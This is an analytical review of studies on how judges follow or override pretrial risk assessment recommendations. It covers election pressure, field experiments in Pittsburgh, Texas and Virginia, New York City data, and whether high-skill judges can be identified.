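Stevenson and Albright both find that judges set money bail much less often after the bill. The effect on release is small, and dropping money bail adds to releases only if the person would otherwise have stayed in jail.

Many defendants who faced money bail still got out before trial. Before the bill, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail, but 63% were released before trial, so about half of those released must have faced money bail at first. Some paid it. Others may have been released after a judge changed the terms, which can happen when Kentucky's pretrial officers notify the court that someone hasn't posted bail within 24 hours.

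A rough calculation suggests who benefited from the bill. Of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, 69 got money bail at first, and about 32 of those 69 got out anyway. If judges had dropped money bail for 15 of the 69 at random, about 8 more people would have gone home. In fact only about 4 more did. Judges therefore seem to have dropped money bail mostly for people who would have got out regardless. (The 31% and the 63% come from different samples, so these numbers are approximate.)

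A cautious judge might well begin by following release recommendations for people who can raise bail money, since most of them would have been released anyway. But these people also tend to have jobs and families, so a judge who was only trying to predict risk might have chosen the same ones.

The studies also cover different cases and years. Albright excluded the offences affected by the citation rule, and her data end just as Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment. Stevenson followed the effects of the whole bill for longer and found that much of the change in bail decisions faded. Albright's estimate therefore covers only the first two years of recommendations and can't show whether their effect lasted.

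### Judges before an election

Elections make it easier to isolate the effect of blame, because public attention to a judge rises as the vote approaches and falls afterwards, while there is no reason to expect defendants to become more or less dangerous on the same schedule.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 before bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017, and the other 38 serve as the comparison group. The tool recommended detention for 20% of defendants. Over the whole period, the judges who faced re-election released 68% of the people the tool recommended detaining, and the comparison group released 67%.

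Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the election, they returned to their usual behavior. This is the best evidence that public pressure affects overrides, because judges' private information about defendants wouldn't improve only for the few weeks around an election.

It also fits the idea that recommendations affect who gets blamed. Releasing someone against the tool's advice is probably a judge's politically riskiest pretrial decision during a campaign, because if that person commits a crime, an opponent can point to both the crime and the ignored warning.

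Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny won't make judges use the tool more effectively. But the study could easily have missed a small benefit. If the judges had detained an extra 10% of high-risk defendants, that would be 2 of every 100 people they saw. If 30% of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.6 points. That is well within the margin of error for one quarter, which is about 2.4 points because the judges facing re-election heard about 860 cases a quarter, according to the paper's counts.

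News of a crime may affect judges in a similar way. Albright points to a finding from the mid-Atlantic study that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of bad publicity could explain this, but a vivid crime could also lead judges to overestimate the danger other defendants pose. The election result is more convincing evidence of fear of blame because an approaching vote gives judges no reason to change their predictions.

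Elections might also help explain why similar reforms have had different results. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and both governors in office during this period supported the reform. Judges there may have had more to fear from ignoring the tool than from following it. But New Jersey changed much of its bail system at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much the appointments mattered.

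### What judges told a sociologist

Some judges who override assessments to protect themselves might say so in interviews. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of the courts. The judges spoke under pseudonyms.

Many judges said public scrutiny made them worry about releasing someone who turned out to be dangerous. One recalled seeing news stories about such cases and thinking it could have happened to any judge. Judges in a southern county had a rule named after the local newspaper, and one defined the rule as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". Esthappan found no comparable pressure on judges who detained low-risk people, and concludes that judges face no political consequences for harsh decisions that go against the score.

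The judges also used scores to shield themselves from blame. One admitted that when a victim wanted a defendant detained, he would sometimes cite the risk assessment to justify release. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge opened by saying that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score didn't support their decision, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and briefly give a moral assessment of the case.

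This is close to what the cost-of-error model predicts. Judges cite the tool when they want to release someone, but can usually ignore it without consequence when they want to detain someone. It also suggests that the recommendation sometimes helps judges do what they already thought was right, since the judge who cited the score to a victim apparently believed the defendant should go home.

But judges also gave Esthappan other reasons for overrides, many of which were predictions about risk, whether or not they were accurate. One judge detained a man with a low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool didn't take into account. She also rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history that she considered a poor guide to current risk. Other judges described practical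 limits. One said her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, and that she used restrictive conditions more often than she wanted to.

Interviews can't show how many overrides each motive explains. The 27 judges interviewed were fewer than half of the 61 who handled bail hearings in these courts, and those most worried about criticism may have been the least willing to talk. A judge may also find it more respectable to attribute an override to danger than to fear of bad publicity. The courtroom observations help a little. Esthappan saw the judge who had talked about extended magazines interrupt a public defender's argument about a low score to order the man's detention, so the judge's actions in court matched the reasons she had given.

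### What fear of blame leaves unexplained

Fear of blame better explains how many people a judge releases than which ones. Suppose two judges release the same share of similar defendants, but one has more failures. A general fear of criticism can't explain the difference, because it would make a judge stricter with everyone. It would also give her a strong reason to rank defendants accurately by risk, since her reputation depends on the people she releases staying out of trouble.

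The best reply is that blame may depend on the charge. Suppose a judge rates the downside of detaining a defendant at 2 points. She rates the blame for a new arrest at 30 points if he was charged with a brutal assault, because of the headlines, but at 10 if he was charged with theft. If a man charged with assault has a 10% chance of a new arrest, her expected blame from releasing him is 3 points, so she detains him. If a man charged with theft has an 18% chance, her expected blame is 1.8 points, so she releases him. A researcher who counts new arrests would conclude that she can't tell which man is riskier, because she detained the one less likely to be arrested again.

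Caution and fear of blame probably drive some overrides, but they don't seem to explain most of the gap between judges and the tool. In the mid-Atlantic results described earlier, judges did no better relative to the tool when only violent arrests were counted. If judges were giving up accuracy on minor crimes to prevent crimes that make the news, they should have done well at preventing violence.

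Lenient overrides are also hard to explain as caution. A judge who cared mainly about avoiding blame would almost never release someone the tool had labelled dangerous, yet the judges in the election study did so about two thirds of the time. Money bail could explain some of these releases, if judges expected it to protect them from blame. But it can't explain the lenient overrides in Dane County, where the judge gave signature bonds to nearly half of the people for whom the printout recommended cash bail.

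The wide variation among Kentucky's judges is a further problem for this view. They worked under the same statute and all could have cited the same recommendation after a bad outcome, yet some followed it most of the time and others almost never. Fear of blame could produce this pattern if some judges faced much closer scrutiny than others, or minded it more. But without a separate measure of that scrutiny, such as local crime coverage or a contested election, the differences could just as well come from judges' beliefs about risk or the purpose of bail.

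## Do missed court dates and new arrests rise when judges follow recommendations more often?

If judges catch dangerous people the tool misses when they make harsh overrides, courts that override less should see clearly more missed court dates and new arrests. If those overrides are mostly errors or caution, these courts should see only a small increase, because they release more people.

Missed court dates and new arrests are likely to rise somewhat on any view, because a person in jail can't miss court or commit a burglary. The views differ on how many more occur with each additional release.

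Most studies that measured outcomes found little or no increase in missed court dates and new arrests. But in the best-designed studies, judges' decisions changed only a little, or only for a few weeks, so those studies could have missed a modest increase.

### Judges who follow the tool and judges who don't

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares judges who use the same tool but follow it at different rates. When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed the tool at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it at low rates, but the recidivism rate did not differ between defendants assigned to the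 two groups.

This is a demanding test of the tool's advice, because the rate covers everyone assigned to a judge, including those she kept in jail. Suppose strict judges release 25 of every 100 people and lenient judges release 75. If 10% of the 50 extra people released were arrested before trial, the lenient judges' rate would be 5 percentage points higher, even though 10% is not a high arrest rate for released defendants. The true difference would be zero only if those 50 people committed almost no crime, or if detention caused about as many arrests as it prevented.

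Detention may cause some arrests, for example when it costs people their jobs, and a study that counts arrests over a long enough period would include those arrests. The lenient judges' defendants may also really have had slightly more arrests, with a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict judges are detaining large numbers of dangerous people when they override recommendations.

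The comparison requires the two groups of judges to have seen similar defendants. The area a judge represents helps predict how often she follows the tool. If judges mostly heard cases from their own areas, differences in local crime could hide an effect of release. This would matter much less if they took turns hearing cases from everywhere. The finding also doesn't show whether missed court dates changed, because recidivism means new offending.

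Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who seldom follow the tool followed it more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety. This goes a little further than their comparison shows, because a strict judge who is told to follow the tool may release different people than a lenient judge releases by choice.

The study also found that when judges departed from the tool, it was often because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped to predict how often she followed the recommendations, but the characteristics the researchers could observe explained only half of the variation between judges.

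The extra weight judges give to criminal history fits poorly with the view that overrides are useful corrections, because that view depends on judges having information the tool doesn't include, and a defendant's record is what most tools capture best. Goh and colleagues found the same habit in New York City, where judges were less likely to follow a recommendation for release on recognizance if the person had recent warrants or convictions, or no current address. The city's tool had already counted all of these and still recommended release. A judge who counts them again adds no information, though she could be right if the tool gives them too little weight.

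### Changes that pushed judges towards the tool

Judges who follow the tool may differ from other judges, so it is better to find something that makes the same judges follow it more. A field experiment in Pittsburgh did this indirectly. Anwar, Bushway and Engberg (2022), in *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings*, worked with a county that could afford public defenders for only about half of its evening, overnight and weekend bail hearings. They drew up a schedule that alternated every two weeks, so that the same shift would have a defender for two weeks and none for the next two. The study ran from April 2019 to March 2020 and compared 2,002 cases from shifts with a defender to 2,089 from shifts without one.

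Pittsburgh's tool never recommends money bail, but judges set it about half the time. They normally decided before the hearing, based on the risk assessment and the charge, without speaking to the defendant. A public defender could talk to the judge at that stage and might mention that the defendant had a job or could stay somewhere away from the alleged victim.

When a defender was present, judges released 60% of people without money bail, compared with 49% otherwise. Their decisions also agreed more often with the tool's recommendation or were more lenient. The share of people who stayed in jail immediately after the hearing fell by 5 percentage points.

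Missed court dates at the next hearing did not rise, but rearrests on charges of third-degree felony theft within six months of the bail hearing did. Anwar and colleagues calculate that the additional theft charges would outweigh the reduction in detention only if a theft charge cost society at least 8.3 times as much as a day in detention, which implies that about eight days of detention were avoided for each additional theft charge. They cite surveys in which people rate the two costs as about equal.

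The experiment is the best evidence that judges can agree with a tool more often without more people missing court, but it tests a mild change. By two weeks after the hearing, the two groups were equally likely to be in jail, because the county reviewed the bail of people the tool recommended releasing, usually within three days, and gave all of them a public defender. The extra freedom therefore mostly lasted only days. Detention also fell only among people without a violent charge, so the results provide little evidence about releasing people accused of violence.

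The defenders gave judges facts about their clients as well as arguments for following the tool. If judges released the people with the most favorable facts, and those facts helped predict who would comply, the additional releases would have been safer than the average release that results when a judge stops overriding the tool. A court that only ordered its judges to follow the tool might see more missed court dates and new arrests than Pittsburgh did.

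Travis County, Texas, had a sharper but shorter change. On January 14, 2013, the county went from using no research-based risk score to scoring more than three quarters of the people booked into its jail. It chose a short checklist from Ohio that covers age, past missed court dates, earlier time in jail, employment, housing and drug use. Pretrial officers sent their recommendations for release to the judge.

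Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after that date. The county hadn't advertised the date, and people probably didn't time crimes around it, so the two groups should have been similar. The new policy raised the use of non-financial bond (release with nothing to pay) by 6.5% and cut pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but some evidence suggested that non-violent crime did.

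In an earlier working paper version of the study, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) counted a person as detained after more than two days in jail. They measured new arrests among all defendants, released or not, and did not include missed court dates among their four outcomes. Low-income defendants seemed to account for most of the change in release, as one would expect if the main effect was to spare people bail they couldn't pay.

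The percentages are relative, so the change was small in absolute terms. If a county had been detaining 40 of every 100 people, an 8.5% cut would release three or four more. Even if half of them were arrested again, that would add fewer than two arrests per 100 bookings, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The Texas results are good evidence against a large increase in violence, but much weaker evidence about whether the people judges stopped detaining were riskier than their scores suggested.

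Travis County also had no tool before 2013, so the study measures the effect of adopting recommendations rather than of overriding fewer of them. The same is true of Kentucky, where Stevenson's before-and-after study linked risk assessment to more missed court dates and more pretrial crime, according to Sloan and colleagues. This is the main result pointing to harm on both outcomes, though Kentucky's 2011 law also changed a great deal else. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the tool's printout raised the judge's agreement with the tool by less than 6 points, and researchers found little overall effect on defendants' behavior.

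### Virginia's trial of the Praxis

Virginia tested its Praxis grid on a much larger scale. In *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015) randomly assigned the state's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One learned to use the Praxis, one learned supervision techniques called STEPS, one learned both, and one carried on as before. Other people in the local justice system also received Praxis training. The trial was fully under way from July 2013 and ran for a year. The researchers followed cases until the end of 2014.

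Officers in every group already had the state's risk score, but before the Praxis they had no guidance on how to turn a score into a recommendation, so each relied on personal judgment. The trial therefore tests the effect of adding recommendations to scores officers already used.

Officers with Praxis training, who mostly followed the grid, were 2.3 times as likely as other officers to recommend release at the defendant's first court appearance. Judges in Praxis areas released people at first appearance about 1.9 times as often as judges elsewhere, after adjustment for other differences. Because agencies were randomly assigned to use the grid, this is fairly strong evidence that structured recommendations lead judges to release more people. However, each group had only about seven agencies, so a couple of unusual ones could affect the result.

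Judges still rejected most of the advice to release. The researchers had both the officer's recommendation and the judge's decision in 26,442 cases from all four groups:

| | Judge released at first appearance | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended release | 2,289 | 5,529 |
| Officer did not recommend release | 695 | 17,929 |

When the officer recommended release, the judge granted it 29% of the time. When the officer didn't, the judge released the person anyway in about 4% of cases. Nearly nine in ten of the disagreements were therefore cases in which the judge was harsher than the officer. (These are departures from the officer's advice, not necessarily from the grid, which officers outside the Praxis areas didn't use.)

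Taken at face value, the trial's results show that Virginia's judges released more people and fewer of them failed. Supervised defendants outside the Praxis areas were 1.3 times as likely as those inside them to miss court or have a new arrest, and 1.2 times as likely to fail in any way, which includes breaking the rules of supervision.

But the researchers measured outcomes only for the 14,382 people whom pretrial agencies supervised, and the Praxis affects who those people are. Suppose an agency supervises 100 people without the Praxis, and 10 of them fail. With the Praxis, judges release 30 more low-risk people to its supervision, and 1 of them fails. The failure rate drops from 10% to about 8.5%, even though nobody behaved better and the number of failures rose. The Praxis could also raise the rate, because it recommends releasing many of the lowest-risk people without supervision, which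 would leave the agency with a riskier group.

Officers also use the Praxis to decide how closely to supervise each person. If officers who used it spent more of their time on the people who needed supervision, that supervision, rather than the judges' release decisions, may have prevented some failures.

The trial's outcome data leave out people released without supervision, who may well have been the majority. In more recent state figures, from 2021 to 2023, courts ordered pretrial supervision for fewer than one in five of the people released. If the additional people released in Praxis areas were unsupervised and often missed court, the outcome data would not include those missed dates. The trial can therefore show that recommendations increase release, but not whether the total number of missed court dates and new arrests rose or fell. To measure those totals, researchers would have had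 to follow everyone arrested in the 29 agencies' areas, including those who stayed in jail.

### Virginia's statewide records

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) combines data from eight state and local systems. It follows adults charged with a jailable offence until the case ends or 15 months have passed, but excludes people who received only a summons.

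In 2023, 87.2% of these defendants were released before trial. Of those, 13.9% were charged with failing to appear, and 18.6% were arrested again in Virginia for an offence that could carry jail time. The 13.9% figure probably understates missed court dates, because someone who misses a hearing and turns up the next morning may never be charged.

The project also reports results by PSA score, and the largest share of defendants scored 1 or 2. Defendants with higher scores were less likely to be released, and those who were released were more likely to miss court or have a new arrest. The PSA evidently ranks Virginia's defendants sensibly by risk, at least among those released.

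These figures can't show whether overrides worked, because the judges never saw the scores. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission calculated them afterwards from automated records, while the state's pretrial officers were still using Virginia's own tool. A judge who detained someone with a PSA score of 2 was therefore not overriding the PSA. The lower release rate at higher scores doesn't mean that judges were following the PSA, since judges consider criminal history and the PSA score is partly based on it.

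Some of the 2023 scores are probably also too low, because the Commission had no out-of-state criminal records for that year. About 30% of the previous year's defendants had such a record.

Yearly totals are a poor test of whether stricter release decisions prevent crime. Between 2020 and 2023, Virginia's release rate fell from 89.5% to 87.2%, and the share of released people with a new arrest fell from 23.5% to 18.6%. New arrests therefore fell from about 21 to about 16 per 100 defendants, while courts released only 2.3 fewer people per 100. Even if every one of those people would have had a new arrest, detaining them would explain less than half of the decline. Most of it must have come from something else, such as changes in policing or in the length of cases after the pandemic, and those other causes could easily hide the effect of a small change in the release rate.

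The records would be more useful for comparing Virginia's own courts. Researchers could link the officers' actual recommendations to missed court dates and new arrests, then check whether these outcomes are more common where judges follow more of the recommendations to release. They would still need a reason to think that the courts see similar defendants, but the comparison would include the unsupervised people whom the Praxis trial left out.

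### Courts where judges kept overriding

Some courts changed little after adopting a tool, which lets researchers study the overrides themselves. In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) studied a large county in the southeastern United States. They found little evidence of shorter detention or more release without money bail after the county adopted its tool, largely because judges often replaced the tool's recommendation with something more punitive and frequently added financial conditions.

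Copp and colleagues also found that this use of discretion was linked to higher rates of pretrial failure. This may directly support the view that overrides are errors, since time in jail can itself lead to later failures.

Overrides would also be linked to more failures if the judges were good at spotting risk. Suppose a judge reads a police report, decides that a man is more dangerous than his low score indicates, and sets bail. The man pays it, gets out and is arrested again. His case adds to the failures that follow overrides, but only because the judge was right about him. The county's judges clearly blocked a reform, but it is less clear that failures would have fallen if they had followed the recommendations.

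In New York City, judges overrode recommendations for release on recognizance most often in violent felony cases. From 2021 to 2023, the city's tool recommended it in 79% of violent felony cases, compared with 88% of all cases, but judges granted it in only 25% of violent felony cases. When the tool recommended release on recognizance in a violent felony case, judges granted it 30% of the time, ordered supervised release 29% of the time, and set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time.

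New York's tool predicts only whether people will attend court, so new arrests could rise if judges followed it more often, even if it predicted attendance perfectly. The city could therefore be used to test whether harsh overrides prevent missed court dates, but not whether they prevent crime.

Judges don't seem to reduce missed court dates much by overriding the tool. Among released people for whom the tool recommended release on recognizance, 90% attended every court date, as did 92% of those with a violent felony charge. Judges chose to release these people or they paid bail, and those who stayed in jail may have been worse risks. If 16% of the people who got bail or detention against the tool's advice would have missed a date, twice the rate for released people with a violent felony charge, then judges set bail for, or detained, more than five people who would have attended every hearing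 for each one who would not.

Judges granted release on recognizance to only 39% of people charged with a violent felony who had the maximum score of 25, even though a score that high makes hidden risk unlikely.

The pattern across charges suggests that many of these judges were considering something other than whether defendants would return to court. They followed a recommendation for release on recognizance in 48% of violent felony assault cases but in only 11% of violent felony firearm and weapons cases. Earlier research that Goh and colleagues cite found that people with felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court. If the judges were worried about shootings, their overrides might prevent some of them, but New York law doesn't allow judges to set bail for that reason.

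Comparing boroughs could show whether harsh overrides prevent missed court dates. When the tool recommended release on recognizance for someone with a non-violent felony charge, judges granted it 72% of the time in the Bronx and between 39% and 43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Judges in Queens followed such recommendations in 50% of non-violent felony cases in 2021 and 40% in 2023, while the citywide rate fell only from 54% to 50%. If harsh overrides do prevent missed dates, attendance among people with the same scores should be worse in the Bronx than in Manhattan, and it should have improved in Queens as judges there became stricter. Goh and colleagues had data on scores and decisions but not on what defendants did afterwards, so they couldn't check either prediction.

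### Results by place

The table shows how much judges' decisions changed alongside each outcome. A difference in outcomes is more informative when judges' behaviour changed a lot and the defendants being compared were similar. No study in the table clearly meets both conditions.

| Place | Design | Following or release | Missed court dates | New arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND study, 2024 | Judges who often follow the tool compared with judges who seldom do | More than three times as many people released | – | No difference in recidivism |
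| Pittsburgh, 2019–2020 | Public defenders present on alternating shifts | Release without money bail 60%, against 49% | No increase at the next hearing | More theft rearrests within six months |
| Travis County, Texas, 2013 | People booked just before and just after the tool arrived | Non-financial bond up 6.5% and detention down 8.5%, for two months at most | Not among the outcomes | No increase in violent crime, possible increase in non-violent crime |
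| Virginia, 2013–2014 | 29 agencies randomized to four groups | Release at first appearance about 1.9 times as common | Lower on a measure combined with new arrests, supervised people only | Lower on the same combined measure, supervised people only |
| Southeastern county | Before and after the tool arrived | Little change, with frequent harsh overrides | Judges' discretion linked to more pretrial failure | Judges' discretion linked to more pretrial failure |
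| New York City, 2021–2023 | Recommendations compared with decisions | Following of release advice fell from 31% to 30% in violent felonies and from 54% to 50% in non-violent felonies | Not measured against overrides | Not predicted by the tool |

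## Which judges outperform the tool, and can they be identified?

A court that bans overrides loses the knowledge of any judges who reliably improve on the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city they studied, or about six of the 62, did better than the tool. The true share could be anywhere from zero to about 22%, and the estimate falls to about 5% when they compare the judges with a machine-learning model instead of the city's checklist.

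### Whether a judge's results last

To test whether judges' good results were just luck, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, keeping the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. They used the first half to predict how each judge would compare with the tool in the second, after pulling the noisiest estimates towards the average. A judge predicted to do 1 percentage point worse than another did 0.69 points worse on average (standard error 0.27). If the differences were all luck, that figure would be close to zero.

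The predictions explained only 8% of the variation in judges' second-half results, though much of that variation was noise. The researchers estimate that the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with judges' true performance in the second half.

Judges therefore seem to differ consistently, but this doesn't prove that the best of them beat the tool. The same pattern would appear if some judges were always slightly worse than the tool and others always much worse. It could also arise if some judges regularly order drug treatment that prevents misconduct.

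### How sure a court can be about one judge

Suppose the defendants a judge releases have a misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) 2 percentage points lower than the tool's at the same release rate. Since most judges do worse than the tool, a good result from a small number of cases is more likely to be luck than skill. The table roughly estimates the chance that the judge is really worse than the tool. It assumes that judges' true results follow a bell curve, with the average judge 2.4 points worse than the tool and 90% of judges worse than it, as in the mid-Atlantic estimates.

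| Cases she has heard | Margin of error | Chance that she is really worse than the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 83% |
| 600 | 3 points | 45% |
| 1,600 | 2 points | 11% |

The judges in the study heard an average of about 610 cases each over three and a half years. Even then, a court could hardly tell whether a typical judge with this result was better than the tool.

Angelova and colleagues therefore study judges in groups instead of identifying individual good ones. They call a judge "low-skill" if there is at least a 90% chance that she is worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. All three judges in the table would count as high-skill, including the one who is probably worse than the tool.

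This cutoff puts 19 judges in the high-skill group. Only 15 of the 62 judges had better results than the tool before any adjustment for luck, so at least four of the 19 did worse than the tool even on raw results. If about six judges in the whole city truly beat the tool, they make up at most a third of the group, so "not clearly worse than the tool" would be a more accurate name for it than "high-skill."

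The cutoff also makes it easier for judges with short records to be classed as high-skill. Without any evidence about a particular judge, the chance that she is worse than the tool is 90%, which is right at the cutoff, so slightly encouraging results are enough to put her in the high-skill group. The high-skill judges heard about 416 cases each, compared with 696 for the others.

### Former police officers and other backgrounds

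A court might hope to pick out its better judges by their backgrounds. The regression results that Angelova and colleagues publish imply these counts:

| Characteristic | High-skill among judges with it | High-skill among judges without it |
|---|---|---|
| Former police officer | 1 of 10 | 18 of 52 |
| Former prosecutor | 2 of 6 | 17 of 56 |
| Law degree | 10 of 24 | 9 of 38 |
| Registered Republican | 7 of 15 | 12 of 47 |
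| Above-median experience | 9 of 29 | 10 of 33 |

Only the difference for former police officers is statistically significant. They were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 11.8). The estimate depends on very few people, since one more high-skill former officer would have cut the gap to about 15 points. Controlling for the other characteristics leaves the estimate the same but raises the standard error to 14.9, so the difference is no longer significant.

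A second measure gives firmer evidence that former police officers do worse than other judges. Their misconduct rates, relative to the tool's, were 2.5 points worse than those of other judges (standard error 0.7), and accounting for the other characteristics barely changes this gap. But 34 of the 43 low-skill judges had never been police officers, so a court that distrusted only former officers would miss most low-skill judges.

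Judges with law degrees were 18 percentage points more likely to be in the high-skill group, and registered Republicans were 21 points more likely, but with only 62 judges, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

A judge's override rate doesn't predict her skill well either. Each extra percentage point was associated with a 1.4-point lower chance of being in the high-skill group, with a standard error of 1.7. The RAND study found that a judge's age, previous occupation and area help predict how often she follows a tool, but a judge who follows it often doesn't necessarily choose the right exceptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who reviewed research on judges and AI advice, call for more work on how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to it.

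### Exceptions to a judge's usual pattern

The two groups of judges override the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. To find out where the groups' results differ, Angelova and colleagues ran their test for noise on each group separately, comparing the judges' decisions with a model of that group's usual pattern.

| Misconduct rate compared with the tool | High-skill group | Low-skill group |
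|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 1.5 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| If judges had followed their usual pattern | 0.2 points worse | 0.7 points worse |
| Effect of exceptions to the pattern | 1.7 points better | 2.8 points worse |

The high-skill judges and the other judges would both have done nearly as well as the tool if they had been consistent. Making exceptions helped the high-skill judges and hurt the others, as one would expect if some judges use private information well and others mostly add noise.

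Luck could also produce some of this pattern. The researchers sorted the judges by their results, so judges whose released defendants happened to behave well were more likely to end up in the high-skill group, and their exceptions would look better than they were. Results persisted between the two halves, which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation, but the true gap between the groups is probably smaller than the table indicates.

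It is also unclear what the high-skill judges knew. When the researchers added other facts from the pretrial report to the model, such as homelessness and the officer's warnings, the advantage from exceptions hardly changed (1.7 points in both cases). The judges may have noticed something in the detailed description of the charges that the researchers didn't code, or combined the facts in ways the model didn't capture.

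### What the better judges seem to do differently

Low-skill and high-skill judges respond differently to some facts that the tool leaves out. Among people with the same risk score and similar records, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges 3 points less likely. Angelova and colleagues report that such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. Aggravating factors, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant threatens the community, do predict it. But low-skill judges were 2 points more likely to release people with an aggravating factor, while it made almost no difference to high-skill judges.

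These habits can explain only a little of the gap in performance. About 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address and 11% had an aggravating factor, so the differences in treatment affected well under 1% of release decisions. The researchers compared 21 characteristics, so about one would probably show a significant difference by chance.

The groups also set different conditions. Low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail (standard error 5.0). High-skill judges were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment (by 9.3 points), forbid contact with a victim (7.2 points), and order supervision (12.8 points). People released by low-skill judges had higher misconduct rates than those released by high-skill judges, by 4.6 points among people released on money bail and 2.9 points among others, but the difference between those two gaps could easily be chance.

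The high-skill judges may get better results because the treatment and supervision they order prevent missed court dates or new arrests, even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous. If so, a court could get much of the benefit by ordering treatment more often while following the tool's advice on whom to release.

High-skill and low-skill judges also seem to react differently to bad news. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the arrest reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower (standard error 1.7) over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Low-skill judges' rates fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms,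 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' release rate down about 12 points in the second shift.

The drop across all judges is well established, but the difference between the groups is less certain (p = 0.064). Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues interpret them as an overreaction, partly because the misconduct rate among released people didn't fall afterwards. That evidence is weak because even if 40% of the extra people detained would have committed misconduct, the rate would have fallen by less than 2 points, which is well within the estimate's margin of error of about 5 points. The quick return to normal is better evidence, since a judge who had learned something useful would have no reason to forget it within a few shifts.

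The researchers asked judges how much weight they gave to 19 factors when deciding whether to set money bail. Twenty-eight judges answered, 11 of them in the high-skill group, according to the published response rates. High-skill judges and the others reported giving similar weight to criminal history and the other facts the tool uses. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to say they gave above-median weight to personal circumstances such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources (standard error 8.1), and 19 percentage points less likely to say they gave above-median weight to race and gender (standard error 9.8).

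The answers fit the court records, in which the high-skill judges ordered more treatment and less money bail. But few judges answered, and they may not have described their own reasoning accurately. Angelova and colleagues describe all of this evidence on how the groups differ as suggestive, which seems right.

### What a ban on overrides would lose

In this city, banning overrides for all judges would be only slightly less accurate than banning them for the low-skill judges alone. The 19 high-skill judges heard about 21% of the cases. If only the 43 low-skill judges had been required to follow the tool's ranking, at their existing release rates, the overall misconduct rate would have been about 2.7 points lower. Making all 62 follow it would have lowered the rate by 2.4 points. Exempting the high-skill judges would therefore have prevented about three more missed court dates or new arrests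 for every 1,000 people released (0.3 points). Even that estimate is probably too high, because some of those judges' apparent skill was likely luck.

A court with better judges or a weaker tool would lose more from a ban on overrides. A ban would also force judges to follow the tool's official cutoff, which they may have good reasons to reject even if the tool ranks people well. A court that wants to keep overrides can instead try to improve them without knowing which judges are good at them.

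### Feedback and report cards

Judges rarely find out how their decisions turned out, and Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling them which people they released later failed. Two of the same researchers, Dobbie and Yang, have planned large trials of feedback. In *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* (2021), they registered a Texas trial that combines public report cards with private feedback. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a plan to include about 50 judges who set bail in felony cases in four counties, and to email those in the treatment group their statistics and personalised tips every month or two.

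In *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, Dobbie and Yang (2022) registered a trial of about 180 judges, due to run from March 2023 to March 2025. Half the judges would learn their own release rates and "good conduct" rates, the share of released people who made their court dates and had no new arrest within three months.

The only reported result is discouraging. In a talk at Brown University, Dobbie described a five-year experiment in two court systems, which may be one of these trials or a related one (The Brown Daily Herald, *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities*, 2026). Judges received training, statistics on racial disparities in their court, and their own release rates. Many had been wrong about their own rates, and the feedback largely corrected their beliefs, but their release decisions stayed the same.

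This is good reason to doubt that statistics alone will change what judges do. It is weaker evidence against the kind of feedback Angelova and colleagues propose, because a judge who learns her release rate still doesn't know which of her exceptions were mistakes. The reported result also covers only whom judges released, not how many of those people missed court or were arrested again.

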